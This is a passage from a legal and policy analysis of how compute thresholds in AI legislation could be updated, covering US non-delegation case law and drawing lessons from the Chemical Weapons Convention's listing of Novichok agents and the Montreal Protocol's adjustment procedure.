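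The department would still have a lot of control over the pause, because when it ended would depend on the department's own staffing and rules. A president could shorten the pause by hiring quickly and issuing permissive rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. Even a government that wanted to end the pause might take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013.

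If the AI department took equally long, about two and a half years, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP at the start would need 6.4 × 10^23 by the end at the slowest rate in the first section's table, and about 10^22 at 16x a year. The pause could therefore cover fewer and fewer of the models it was meant to stop while the department that might correct the threshold was still hiring staff.

Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. Both federal bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

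| Instrument | Compute threshold | Who can change it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | The Commerce Secretary, after consulting other officials | Revoked in 2025 |
| SB 1047, California | 10^26, plus a cost test | A state agency, with an expert board's approval | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | 10^26 | The legislature, after yearly advice | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | 10^26 | Probably only the legislature | Signed in 2025 |
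| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | Congress and the president, on the Energy Secretary's proposal | Introduced in 2025 |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25, for the pause | Congress, unless the bill expressly lets the department do it | Introduced in 2026 |

### How much guidance Congress must give

The Constitution allows Congress to let an agency set a threshold. Article I gives Congress all federal legislative power, and the non-delegation doctrine bars Congress from transferring it. But since *J.W. Hampton* (1928), a tariff case, the Supreme Court has let agencies make binding rules as long as the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them.

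The Court has struck down federal laws for failing this test in only two cases, both in 1935. In *Panama Refining*, Congress had let the president ban certain oil shipments without saying when he should. In *Schechter Poultry*, it had let him approve "codes of fair competition" that trade associations had drafted. In both cases, people who broke the rules could face prison or criminal fines.

Judges have since accepted very general instructions. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency to set pollution limits "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Court unanimously upheld this instruction and did not require Congress to supply a formula for how much pollution is too much. A law telling an agency to set a FLOP limit at the level needed to protect public safety would look quite similar. But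 the Court said that Congress must give more guidance when it grants broader power, and a power to ban most advanced AI research would be broad.

For a time the doctrine seemed about to become stricter. *Gundy v. United States* (2019) concerned a law that let the Attorney General decide how its registration rules applied to sex offenders convicted before it passed. The government won 5–3, but only four of the five justices endorsed the usual test. The fifth, Samuel Alito, said he would support reconsidering it if a majority wanted to. Neil Gorsuch argued in dissent that Congress must make the policy decisions itself and may leave others only to "fill up the details" or find the facts on which a rule depends.

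In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court kept the existing test by six votes to three. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" money from telecoms companies to support services for poor and rural customers. The challengers said Congress should have set a rate or a maximum, but the majority disagreed. Chief Justice John Roberts, who had joined Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy*, voted with the majority.

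A FLOP statute therefore probably doesn't need a minimum number to be constitutional. It might even satisfy Gorsuch. If Congress banned models above a certain level of ability and asked an agency only to work out how much compute now produces that ability, the agency would mostly be finding facts. That argument is weaker because estimates of algorithmic progress are disputed, and an agency that had to choose between 3x and 16x a year would also be exercising judgment.

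### A temporary crime made by an agency

*Touby v. United States* (1991) is the closest precedent for a criminal compute threshold. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby were convicted of manufacturing a stimulant called Euphoria. No act of Congress named the drug, but the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had temporarily added it to Schedule I, the most restricted category. The Toubys argued that Congress had let officials create a crime.

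The power came from a 1984 amendment meant to stop chemists from altering a banned drug slightly and selling the result while the government worked through the normal listing procedure. The temporary procedure had several limits:

1. The Attorney General, who had passed the task to the DEA, had to find that listing was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety".
2. Before deciding, the Attorney General had to consider the drug's history of abuse, the scale of that abuse and the risk to public health.
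3. The government had to publish a notice 30 days before the order, inform the health secretary and consider any comments the secretary sent.
4. The listing expired after a year, with one possible extension of six months.

The Toubys argued that an intelligible principle isn't enough when breaking the rule is a crime. The Court admitted that its earlier cases weren't clear on this, but it didn't settle the point because it found that these limits would satisfy a stricter test anyway. It upheld the convictions unanimously and noted that defendants could challenge a listing at their trial. Thurgood Marshall and Harry Blackmun wrote separately to say that the right to do so was essential to their votes.

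Congress had fixed the penalties itself, which also mattered. In *Grimaud* (1911), the Court had already upheld prosecutions for breaking the Agriculture Secretary's grazing rules because Congress, not the Secretary, had made violations a crime and set the punishment.

Permanent listing gives government scientists more power. The Attorney General must ask the health department for an evaluation, and the department's scientific and medical findings are binding. If the department recommends against controlling a drug, the Attorney General can't control it by this route. So American law already lets an expert department block an extension of the criminal law, although that department answers to the president.

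The temporary power has let the DEA act quickly, but Congress has then struggled to make the ban permanent. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned a whole class of fentanyl-related substances. Congress had by then lengthened the limit on such bans to two years, with a possible third. As the first two years ran out, Congress extended the ban by statute, and it did so several more times before making it permanent in July 2025. An emergency compute limit could also be extended repeatedly, leaving developers unsure whether it would last beyond the next expiry date.

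### Why Congress can't simply veto a new number

For about fifty years, Congress gave agencies wide powers and kept the right to cancel particular decisions. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and immigration officials let him remain. Immigration law allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule them, and the House of Representatives did so in his case.

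The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Congress therefore could not copy the EU procedure and let one chamber block a new compute threshold, and it could not give that power to a congressional committee either.

Congress can lawfully check an agency's change to a threshold in three ways. It can require approval by joint resolution, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does. It can make the agency wait, say for 60 days, to leave time to pass a law against the change. Or it can rely on the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress cancel a recent rule by joint resolution and protects the resolution from a Senate filibuster.

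The 1996 Act is a weak check on a sitting president, who can veto a resolution cancelling the administration's own rule. Congress had used it successfully only once before 2017. The Act can also make it harder to update a threshold that needs repeated revision, because after a cancellation the agency can't issue a rule that is "substantially the same" without new legislation. If Congress cancelled a cut from 10^25 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, developers could argue that the agency had also lost the power to choose 4 × 10^24 the following year. A statute on compute thresholds should say that a cancellation applies only to the specific number cancelled.

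### Moving the line by interpretation

An agency without express power to change a definition might try to reinterpret it. This was always risky under a criminal law, and it became riskier after *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute and to decide its meaning themselves.

A court can strike down an agency's rule if it extends a ban beyond what the statute covers, as happened with bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire very quickly. Federal law had restricted machine guns for decades, and the agency enforcing it had said that most bump stocks didn't count as machine guns. After a mass shooting in Las Vegas, the agency changed its interpretation in 2018 and told owners to destroy the devices or hand them in. The ban had been in effect for five years when the Supreme Court decided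 in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) that the statute didn't cover bump stocks and the ban therefore had no legal basis.

The Sanders–Casar department could face the same problem. If it announced that a system matching human ability in half of all domains was superintelligence, a defendant would point out that the sponsors had changed "a broad range" to "most" and "match or exceed" to "exceed". Courts would not have to defer to the department's reading.

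A threshold change is much safer from legal challenge if the statute expressly gives the agency power to make it. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress may authorise an agency to define a term or fill in the details, and courts then check that the agency has stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. Courts also still defer to agencies on technical facts. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), a dispute over nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said judges must be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An estimate of algorithmic progress would be a prediction of this kind.

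Charlie Bullock and colleagues at the Institute for Law and AI examined these problems in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024). They treat what to put in the statutory definition and what to leave to the agency's more detailed one as a central choice for drafters, and they list the end of judicial deference to agencies among the obstacles to rapid updates. Another obstacle is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. A ban on training advanced AI would surely be such a decision, so Congress should state outright that the agency may lower the criminal limit, even if that makes the bill harder to pass.

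### A criminal FLOP limit that might survive

Suppose Congress made it a felony to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and let an agency change the number "as it considers appropriate". This would resemble the oil law in *Panama Refining*, and a court might well strike the power down. A safer version could work like this:

- Congress sets the first number, defines the offence and fixes the maximum sentence. The offence requires the developer to know that the run exceeds the limit.
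- The agency may lower the number only if it finds that models trained below it can now match what models at 10^25 FLOP could do when the law passed, or that they give serious help with weapons of mass destruction.
- Before deciding, it must consider test results, evidence of algorithmic progress and the cost to lawful research.
- It can't go below 10^23 FLOP.
- It must publish its reasons and wait at least 30 days. An emergency order can take effect sooner but expires after a year.
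- Defendants may challenge the number at trial, and developers may challenge it in court before they start a run.

The required finding matters most constitutionally, because it supplies the principle that was missing in *Panama Refining*. The list of evidence, the expiry date and the right of challenge correspond to the safeguards in *Touby*. The minimum of 10^23 may be unnecessary after *Consumers' Research*, but it would help defend the delegation if a court applied a stricter test to crimes, and it would assure universities that their smaller projects would not be prohibited. It would also prevent the agency from lowering the threshold further if smaller systems became dangerous. If the threshold fell 16-fold each year, it would reach 10^23 in about 20 months, and Congress would then have to act again.

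A new threshold would apply only to later conduct, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. As with ControlAI's draft, legal certainty would also require a transition rule for runs already under way.

The board of experts should advise the agency and leave the final decision to it. People who exercise significant federal authority must generally be officers of the United States, appointed by the president, a department head or a court, so a panel of company scientists or foreign officials could not lawfully set a criminal limit. In *Consumers' Research*, a private company calculated the figures behind the telecoms charge, and the Court accepted this because the Commission supervised the company and made the final decision. A number chosen by a treaty body would raise a related problem, which a federal appeals court considered in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a case about ozone-depleting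 chemicals.

Courts have limited power to make a reluctant agency update a threshold. Federal courts can compel agency action that has been unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, but since *Norton v. SUWA* (2004) they do so only for a specific step that the law requires. A duty to update the threshold "as needed", like the one in Biden's order, would be hard to enforce. If a statute instead required the agency to issue a reasoned decision every six months, a court could order it to issue one, but not to lower the threshold.

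## The Chemical Weapons Convention: adding Novichok agents to the schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states, has three lists, called schedules, of poisons and the ingredients for making them. States must declare their work with listed chemicals and let inspectors check it, but the treaty bans the use of any chemical, listed or not, to poison people. The treaty took effect in April 1997, and its members have revised the schedules only once since then. They added the Novichok nerve agents after an attacker used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, and the change became binding 27 months after the attack.

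### How a poison gets onto the list

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can propose a change to the schedules. The state sends the text to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that runs the treaty. The Director-General circulates the proposal and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences. The 41-member Executive Council must recommend approval or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.

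Every member state then has 90 days to object to the Council's recommendation. If none does, the recommendation becomes the decision, a procedure called tacit acceptance. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the member states, and it binds all of them without ratification. Even if every step took the maximum time allowed, an unopposed proposal would become binding in about a year.

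A single state can delay a listing by objecting, but it needs allies to stop it. After an objection, the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a vote, must decide on the proposal at its next session. The Conference seeks consensus, but if there is still none after a 24-hour delay, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

Amending the treaty itself is much harder. A third of the members, currently 65 states, must support holding an Amendment Conference. At least 97 must then vote for the amendment, and a single vote against defeats it. The amendment takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it, so one slow parliament can delay it for everyone. The drafters applied the simpler procedure to all changes to the schedules, which leaves opponents little room to argue that a particular listing is important enough to require a full amendment.

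### Where 826 days went

On 4 March 2018, an attacker in Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The British government blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. On 30 June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent and later died.

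According to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks on 16 October 2018. The change became binding 600 days later.

| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Poisoning in Salisbury | – |
| 16 October 2018 | Joint proposal by the three states | 226 |
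| 14 January 2019 | Council recommends approval | 90 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 85 |
| 27 November 2019 | Conference adopts the change | 232 |
| 10 December 2019 | Director-General notifies all members | 13 |
| 7 June 2020 | Change becomes binding | 180 |

More than a quarter of the time passed before any state made a proposal. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, describes Council meetings in April 2018 where Italy wanted the OPCW's staff and scientists to propose measures, and Russia itself recommended that the Director-General draft changes to the schedules. But only a member state can start the procedure. Kelle, a former OPCW official, thinks the governments hadn't fully appreciated this.

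The Council used all 90 of its days. Russia distanced itself from the Council's consensus without blocking it, then objected about five days before the proposal would have passed by default. If nobody had objected, the change could have become binding in October 2019, about eight months earlier than it did. Much of that delay arose because the objection came in April and the Conference normally meets once a year, in November. Miotti's yearly conference could easily have the same problem.

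Russia had meanwhile made its own proposal. The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) gives the date as 29 November 2018. It had five parts:

- Two covered small subsets of the Novichok families in the joint proposal.
- One added a single Novichok that the joint proposal had left out.
- One added carbamates, a different class of nerve agent that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons.
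- The last added a group of chemicals that some published sources had described as Novichoks.

The Director-General's evaluation found that the last group didn't meet the criteria for Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled of the three lists. The Council rejected the whole proposal in February 2019. Burundi objected to that decision on the same day Russia objected to the joint proposal, so both proposals went to the Conference.

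Diplomats bargained during the wait. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) report in *Updating the CWC* that Russia offered to merge the two texts, but the three sponsors refused and insisted on separate decisions. In September Russia dropped the disputed group. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) reports that the Conference then adopted both proposals by consensus within seconds, with one fall of the gavel. The decisions added the carbamates Russia wanted and the much wider Novichok entries the other three states wanted.

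Governments had the last 180 days to prepare. The OPCW (2020) issued guidance on what they would have to declare and which sites inspectors would visit.

### Scientists without a vote

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board consists of independent experts who advise the Director-General. It can't propose changes to the schedules or vote on them. In the spring of 2018 the Director-General asked the board to review new types of nerve agent and asked member states to send it information. By early July, more than three months before any state proposed a change, the board had recommended that member states consider whether the schedules needed changing.

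The Board hasn't published its full advice. Costanzi and Koblentz write that the Board reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichoks, which would have supported putting them on Schedule 1, since that list is for chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons. The Board also looked at Novichoks in 2011, but the chemical structures in published sources contradicted one another and it could not verify them.

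The Board's scientists lacked evidence partly because some governments withheld it. Costanzi and Koblentz say that Western governments knew about the Soviet programme by the 1990s but kept Novichoks out of the treaty negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new poison. An AI technical body would have the same problem if developers or intelligence services withheld their most worrying results.

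The Director-General's evaluation of the Russian proposal probably affected the outcome more than the Board's advice did. Neither was binding, and the Conference could have listed the disputed chemicals anyway. But the evaluation gave other governments a technical reason to reject part of the proposal and gave Russia a way to back down without conceding anything about Salisbury.

### Listing a family or a single chemical

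The two proposals also differed in how broadly they defined each entry. Kelle calculates that the joint proposal's family descriptions covered at least 300 billion theoretically possible molecules, while the corresponding Russian entries covered seven molecules. Russia complained that the broad version might include chemicals that weren't very toxic. However, chemists can evade a narrow entry by slightly altering a molecule, as they did with American drug bans.

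The Conference accepted the broad families but listed the additional Novichok agent from Russia's proposal as a single chemical. In April 2020, before the change became binding, Costanzi and Koblentz urged states to replace this entry with a family of chemicals and to add another missing Novichok family.

States took more than two years to update the schedules. Less than three months after they finished, in August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who survived. Samples analysed for the OPCW contained a nerve agent that wasn't listed, although it combined features of two of the new entries.

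Wide entries are also harder to apply. A chemist can compare a molecule with a family description, but Kelle points out that this is impractical for many of the officials who enforce the rules. A compute threshold is easier to apply in this respect.

### Little need, or too little agreement?

The schedules stayed the same for 23 years partly because governments seldom needed to change them. Under the treaty's general-purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This made Novichoks illegal as weapons from the day the treaty took effect, so listing them added declarations and inspections but wasn't needed to ban them. The Associated Press's *Novichok, nerve agent used in Russian ex-spy poisoning* (2019) called the schedule a list of banned substances,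 a common but misleading shorthand.

That explanation isn't enough, though, because inspections are useful and Western governments had known for decades that the list was incomplete. They chose to keep Novichoks secret rather than try to list them and make them subject to inspection. This is a drawback of any public list from which readers could learn something dangerous. A FLOP limit doesn't have it, but a detailed list of forbidden training methods might.

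Disagreement better explains why the schedules weren't revised a second time. After the 2020 poisoning, the United Kingdom and 44 other states formally asked Russia to explain what had happened. Russia replied with a long compilation of documents that, in Kelle's account, didn't address their questions. No state requested a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest tool for checking a suspected violation. Kelle suggested that states reaffirm the general-purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference, but the conference ended without an agreed final document.

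Still, the members agreed in 2019, when they were already fighting bitterly over Salisbury and over chemical attacks in Syria. The possibility of a two-thirds vote probably helped, because Russia couldn't expect to block the change alone. A more cautious explanation of the record than deadlock alone is that the general ban gives governments less reason to revise the list, because they have to spend a year or more on diplomacy to list something that is already illegal as a weapon.

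### What the general ban protects, and what it misses

In September 2018, British prosecutors charged two Russian suspects with offences including the use and possession of a Novichok contrary to the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. Using a chemical weapon carries up to life imprisonment under the Act, which copies the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon. Because that definition depends on a chemical's intended purpose, prosecutors could bring the charge 21 months before Novichoks were added to the schedules. If the treaty and the Act had banned only listed chemicals, the attackers would still have faced charges of attempted murder, but the treaty would have let states make and stockpile the poison until June 2020. The agent used on Navalny two months later would have been outside the ban even then.

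The general ban made Novichoks illegal, but it didn't give inspectors the declarations they needed to look for them, and the schedules were slow to change. Costanzi and Koblentz explain that states didn't have to declare facilities for the newly listed chemicals if they had dismantled those facilities before the change took effect. In April 2018, a month after the attack in Salisbury, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, Novichoks were first developed. A faster revision would have left less time to do this.

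A poison's absence from the list can also help a government argue that the treaty does not apply. In February 2026, five European governments announced that tests had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from Alexey Navalny, who had died in prison two years earlier. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) accuses Russia of breaching the Convention. Russia replied that epibatidine falls outside the Convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. Its representative argued that only the separate treaty on biological weapons should cover toxins, according to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*.

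This argument is weak. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) lists two toxins, saxitoxin and ricin, and makes clear that the schedules don't define chemical weapons. But an entry for epibatidine would have made the argument harder to attempt, although investigators would still have had to establish who poisoned Navalny. The British foreign ministry's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* (October 2026) supports a network of laboratories that can identify toxins, which would help enforce the general ban whether or not a toxin is listed.

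### A broad ban for AI

Listing a chemical in the schedules mainly brings declarations and inspections, along with some limits on production, so the schedules work much like a trigger threshold. The ban is in a separate rule that doesn't need updating. An AI law could copy this by banning a kind of system in words and using a compute threshold to decide which training runs to inspect. If the threshold became outdated, inspectors would miss some dangerous runs, but those runs would still be illegal.

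A law that banned only training above 10^24 FLOP would have no such protection. In 826 days, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 12, even at the slowest rate in the first section's table.

The draft by Scher and colleagues already bans superintelligence in words as well as setting FLOP limits. But a ban based on purpose is easier for honest people to follow. A company that makes a toxic chemical for medicine knows it doesn't intend to poison anyone. An equally well-intentioned AI developer may not know whether its next model will be superintelligent, so it would still need a numerical limit to know where to stop.

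A ban on superintelligence also can't rely on punishment afterwards in the way the Chemical Weapons Convention can. After a poisoning, investigators can identify an unlisted agent from a blood sample and use the general ban against whoever was responsible. That is too late for the victim, but it can still deter the next attack.

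## The Montreal Protocol: tighter limits that bind every party without ratification

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty limiting chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members, called parties, can tighten the limits on a listed chemical at one of their regular meetings, and the new limits bind every party without ratification. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from seven meetings since 1990. By comparison, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have revised their schedules once. The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties, which amounts to universal ratification, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

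### Adjustments and amendments

An adjustment changes the limits on a chemical already in the treaty's annexes. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it.

The parties adopted both the adjustments and the amendment at their London meeting in June 1990. The adjustments took effect about eight months later, on 7 March 1991. The amendment needed 20 ratifications, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision III/1* shows that only two states had ratified it by the next meeting, in June 1991. The amendment came into force in August 1992, 25 months after its adoption. By July 1993, 65 parties had ratified it, according to a United Nations handbook.

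Article 2(9) sets the procedure for adjustments. The current text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, works like this:

1. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting.
2. The parties make every effort to reach consensus.
3. If that fails, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote of those present and voting. The votes in favour must include a majority of the voting developing countries and a majority of the other voting countries.
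4. The decision binds all parties six months after the United Nations formally notifies them of it, unless the decision sets another date.

Suppose 100 developing countries and 50 others vote on a proposal. If every developing country votes yes and all the others vote no, the proposal has a two-thirds majority but still fails, because it also needs at least 26 votes from the other 50.

The parties appear to have adopted every adjustment by consensus, without ever holding such a vote. The rule may still have helped, because a government that expects to lose a vote has more reason to bargain. A government that opposes an adjustment can't opt out of it. It can leave the treaty with a year's notice, but the remaining parties must then stop trading the controlled chemicals with it.

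Some treaties instead let each state decide whether to accept a new listing. In one example from *Treaty Amendment Procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, China had accepted 11 of 20 added substances, India eight and Australia none. The survey also reports a worry that stricter procedures may bind states without their consent, especially states with few diplomats to follow the negotiations.

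Under the original 1987 text, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the heaviest users a collective veto. The London Amendment, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), replaced this condition with the two majorities.

Neither version would easily solve the deadlock problem in the AI treaty drafts. If votes depended on each country's share of AI compute, a country with more than half of it could block any change alone. If the rule required a majority of the countries with frontier AI companies, and only the United States and China counted, both would have to agree, so each would keep the veto that Scher and colleagues give it. The Montreal rule prevents a single-country veto only when each group has several members.

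### What an adjustment can't do

Adjustments to a chemical's limits bind all parties, unless the chemical was added by amendment. In that case, the adjustments bind only the states that accepted the amendment.

The 1987 text seemed to let parties add chemicals more quickly, since a decision to add one would take effect once two-thirds of the voting parties had accepted it. The London Amendment deleted that provision. States were apparently willing to be bound by new limits on chemicals they had already agreed to control, but wanted to decide separately on each extension of the treaty.

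A compute treaty could draw the same distinction. Lowering the prohibited threshold from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP would be an adjustment, while a first limit on inference compute would need an amendment. That would protect states from unexpected extensions of the ban, but slow the treaty's response if developers found a way to give models dangerous abilities without much training.

Article 2(9) offers a partial answer by letting the parties adjust each chemical's ozone-depleting potential, a weight that compares the damage the chemical does with the damage a standard CFC does. The parties cut the weight of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. An AI treaty could similarly count post-training compute from the start and let states adjust its weight. If one operation in post-training improved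 a model as much as ten in pre-training, it could count as ten towards the limit.

### Three timetables for CFCs

CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In 1987 the parties agreed to halve consumption by the end of the century, and within five years they had agreed to phase it out completely by 1996. The table shows the consumption permitted in developed countries as a percentage of the 1986 level. It draws on the Ozone Secretariat's texts of the original protocol and of the London and Copenhagen adjustments, *Annex I* (1990) and *Annex I* (1992).

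| Year | Agreed in 1987 | Agreed in 1990 | Agreed in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The 1987 timetable would have allowed total consumption from 1994 to 2000 of almost five times the 1986 amount. The 1990 version reduced this to about two and a half times the 1986 amount, and the 1992 version to half of it, apart from uses that the parties agreed were essential. Developing countries had ten more years to comply.

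The 1990 timetable was looser at first because the parties dropped a 20 percent cut due in July 1993 in exchange for much larger cuts later. An adjustment can therefore relax a limit as well as tighten it.

The original 50 percent cut also had an unusual default. It would apply from July 1998 unless two-thirds of the voting parties, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise, so a deadlock would not have stopped it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a deadlock instead causes an emergency cut to lapse and restores the old threshold. A compute treaty could schedule a threefold reduction in the threshold every year and require a vote to stop it. But if algorithmic progress slowed, a deadlock could leave harmless research under an ever stricter ban.

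CFC producers had some warning of these changes. Under the London text, the parties were to review the timetable in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it, so companies knew when the next review was due and that it would probably bring faster cuts. They still had to adapt quickly. The parties agreed the Copenhagen adjustments in November 1992, these became binding on 22 September 1993, and the 75 percent cut began on 1 January 1994.

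The Copenhagen changes took ten months to become binding because the six-month period starts only when the United Nations notifies the parties. Proposals also need six months' notice before a meeting, so an adjustment on the London or Copenhagen schedule takes at least 14 to 16 months from proposal to binding limit. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about fourfold at the slowest rate in the first section's table and more than a hundredfold at the fastest.

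### How the panels feed decisions

The parties must base adjustments on assessments that they commission at least every four years. Separate expert panels, none of which has a vote, assess the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals.

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, set up in 1990, tells the parties which of a chemical's uses industry can do without, how soon and at what cost. Its members include people from companies that make or use the chemicals. It has committees for particular sectors, and it reports every year so the parties don't have to wait for the next full assessment. An AI body that reported only every four years would be far too slow. Even if the compute needed for a given ability fell only 3x a year, it would fall 81-fold between assessments.

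This division of labour would suit a compute threshold, because evidence that a model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP is dangerous doesn't show how much lawful research a lower limit would stop. One group of experts could assess the danger and another the effect on research, and states could then weigh both assessments.

Science influenced the 1992 decision. India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* attributes the earlier dates to reports that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected. But Chemical Week's *Copenhagen delegates advance phaseout of ozone depleters* notes that the new dates matched plans the United States and Europe had announced earlier that year. The parties still had to bargain over the details. One option in an early draft from the Ozone Secretariat kept the limit at 50 percent from 1995. A revised draft had 25 percent from 1994, with the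 figure in square brackets to show that the parties hadn't agreed on it. The adjustment procedure helped extend the new dates to the rest of the world, but it's less clear that it could have forced them on unwilling major producers.

### Methyl bromide and the pressure to loosen

Farmers inject methyl bromide into soil to kill pests before planting. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) reports that in 1995 the parties agreed that developed countries would phase it out by 2010. In 1997 the parties changed the deadline to 2005. They also allowed exemptions for "critical uses", because many growers had no comparable substitute.

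A government that wants an exemption nominates the uses and amounts. The technology panel and its methyl bromide committee evaluate the request and recommend an amount, and the parties decide. Under guidelines from 1997, the parties should permit new production only if users have taken all feasible steps to reduce their needs and existing stocks aren't sufficient.

*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2006 ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, describes the American request for 2005. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began collecting applications in May 2002, and in February 2003 the government asked for about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked over the proposed exemptions that November. At an extra meeting in March 2004, they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could be newly produced.

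That new production was about 30 percent of the American level in 1991, the same as the limit for 2003 and 2004. So in its first year, the ban didn't require the United States to cut production below the previous year's limit. The exemptions shrank over the following decade, and the United States stopped asking for them after 2016. They gave growers time to adapt, but they also let governments reopen the deal every year.

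The carve-outs in the draft by Scher and colleagues could create similar pressure, since a government could support its own company's request for one without openly opposing the ban. Methyl bromide users at least had to ask for a quantity, and the draft could usefully require the same of anyone requesting a carve-out.

### An exemption that US courts wouldn't police

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the EPA over its rule implementing the 2005 exemption. It argued that the agency had approved the maximum new production without first subtracting existing stocks, had let other users draw on those stocks, and hadn't checked whether growers could manage with less. The record suggested that the stockpile was at least as large as the whole exemption. An industry group joined the case on the EPA's side, and its law firm, Wiley Rein & Fielding, said the group's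 members made or imported all the methyl bromide in the United States.

NRDC lost because the conditions came from decisions that the parties made after the United States ratified the treaty. The court held that these decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts couldn't enforce them. If the decisions were law, the judges reasoned, either Congress had delegated lawmaking to an international body or the parties could amend a treaty without the Senate. They argued that if the United States had a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and officials later met and agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think that American law had changed. The judges treated the exemption decisions as political commitments that other governments could enforce only by negotiation.

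NRDC also challenged the 2007 exemption, but the same court ruled that the 2006 judgment barred the claim, according to FindLaw's *Natural Res. Def. Council v. EPA* (2008).

Adjustments have a stronger legal basis than the exemption decisions. The Protocol makes them binding, and the Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". The Act also requires the EPA to issue a faster phase-out rule if the parties speed up the treaty's timetable, so companies have to obey an American regulation rather than a number set at a diplomatic meeting. Both sides in the case agreed that the exemption decisions weren't adjustments, so the court didn't have to rule on adjustments. The court's worry about international lawmaking could apply to adjustments too. The non-delegation doctrine would also matter more if breaking the limit were a serious crime.

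Congress has also limited the effect of later adjustments. For methyl bromide, it told the EPA to follow the phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and not to impose a stricter one. If the parties had later set an even earlier deadline, the EPA would have needed new legislation to follow them.

Congress could most safely implement an AI treaty by requiring an agency to adopt each new threshold by regulation, within limits set in the statute. The agency should also write the conditions of any carve-out into the developer's permit, because an American court might refuse to enforce conditions that exist only in a decision of the treaty body.

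### How far the comparison with AI holds

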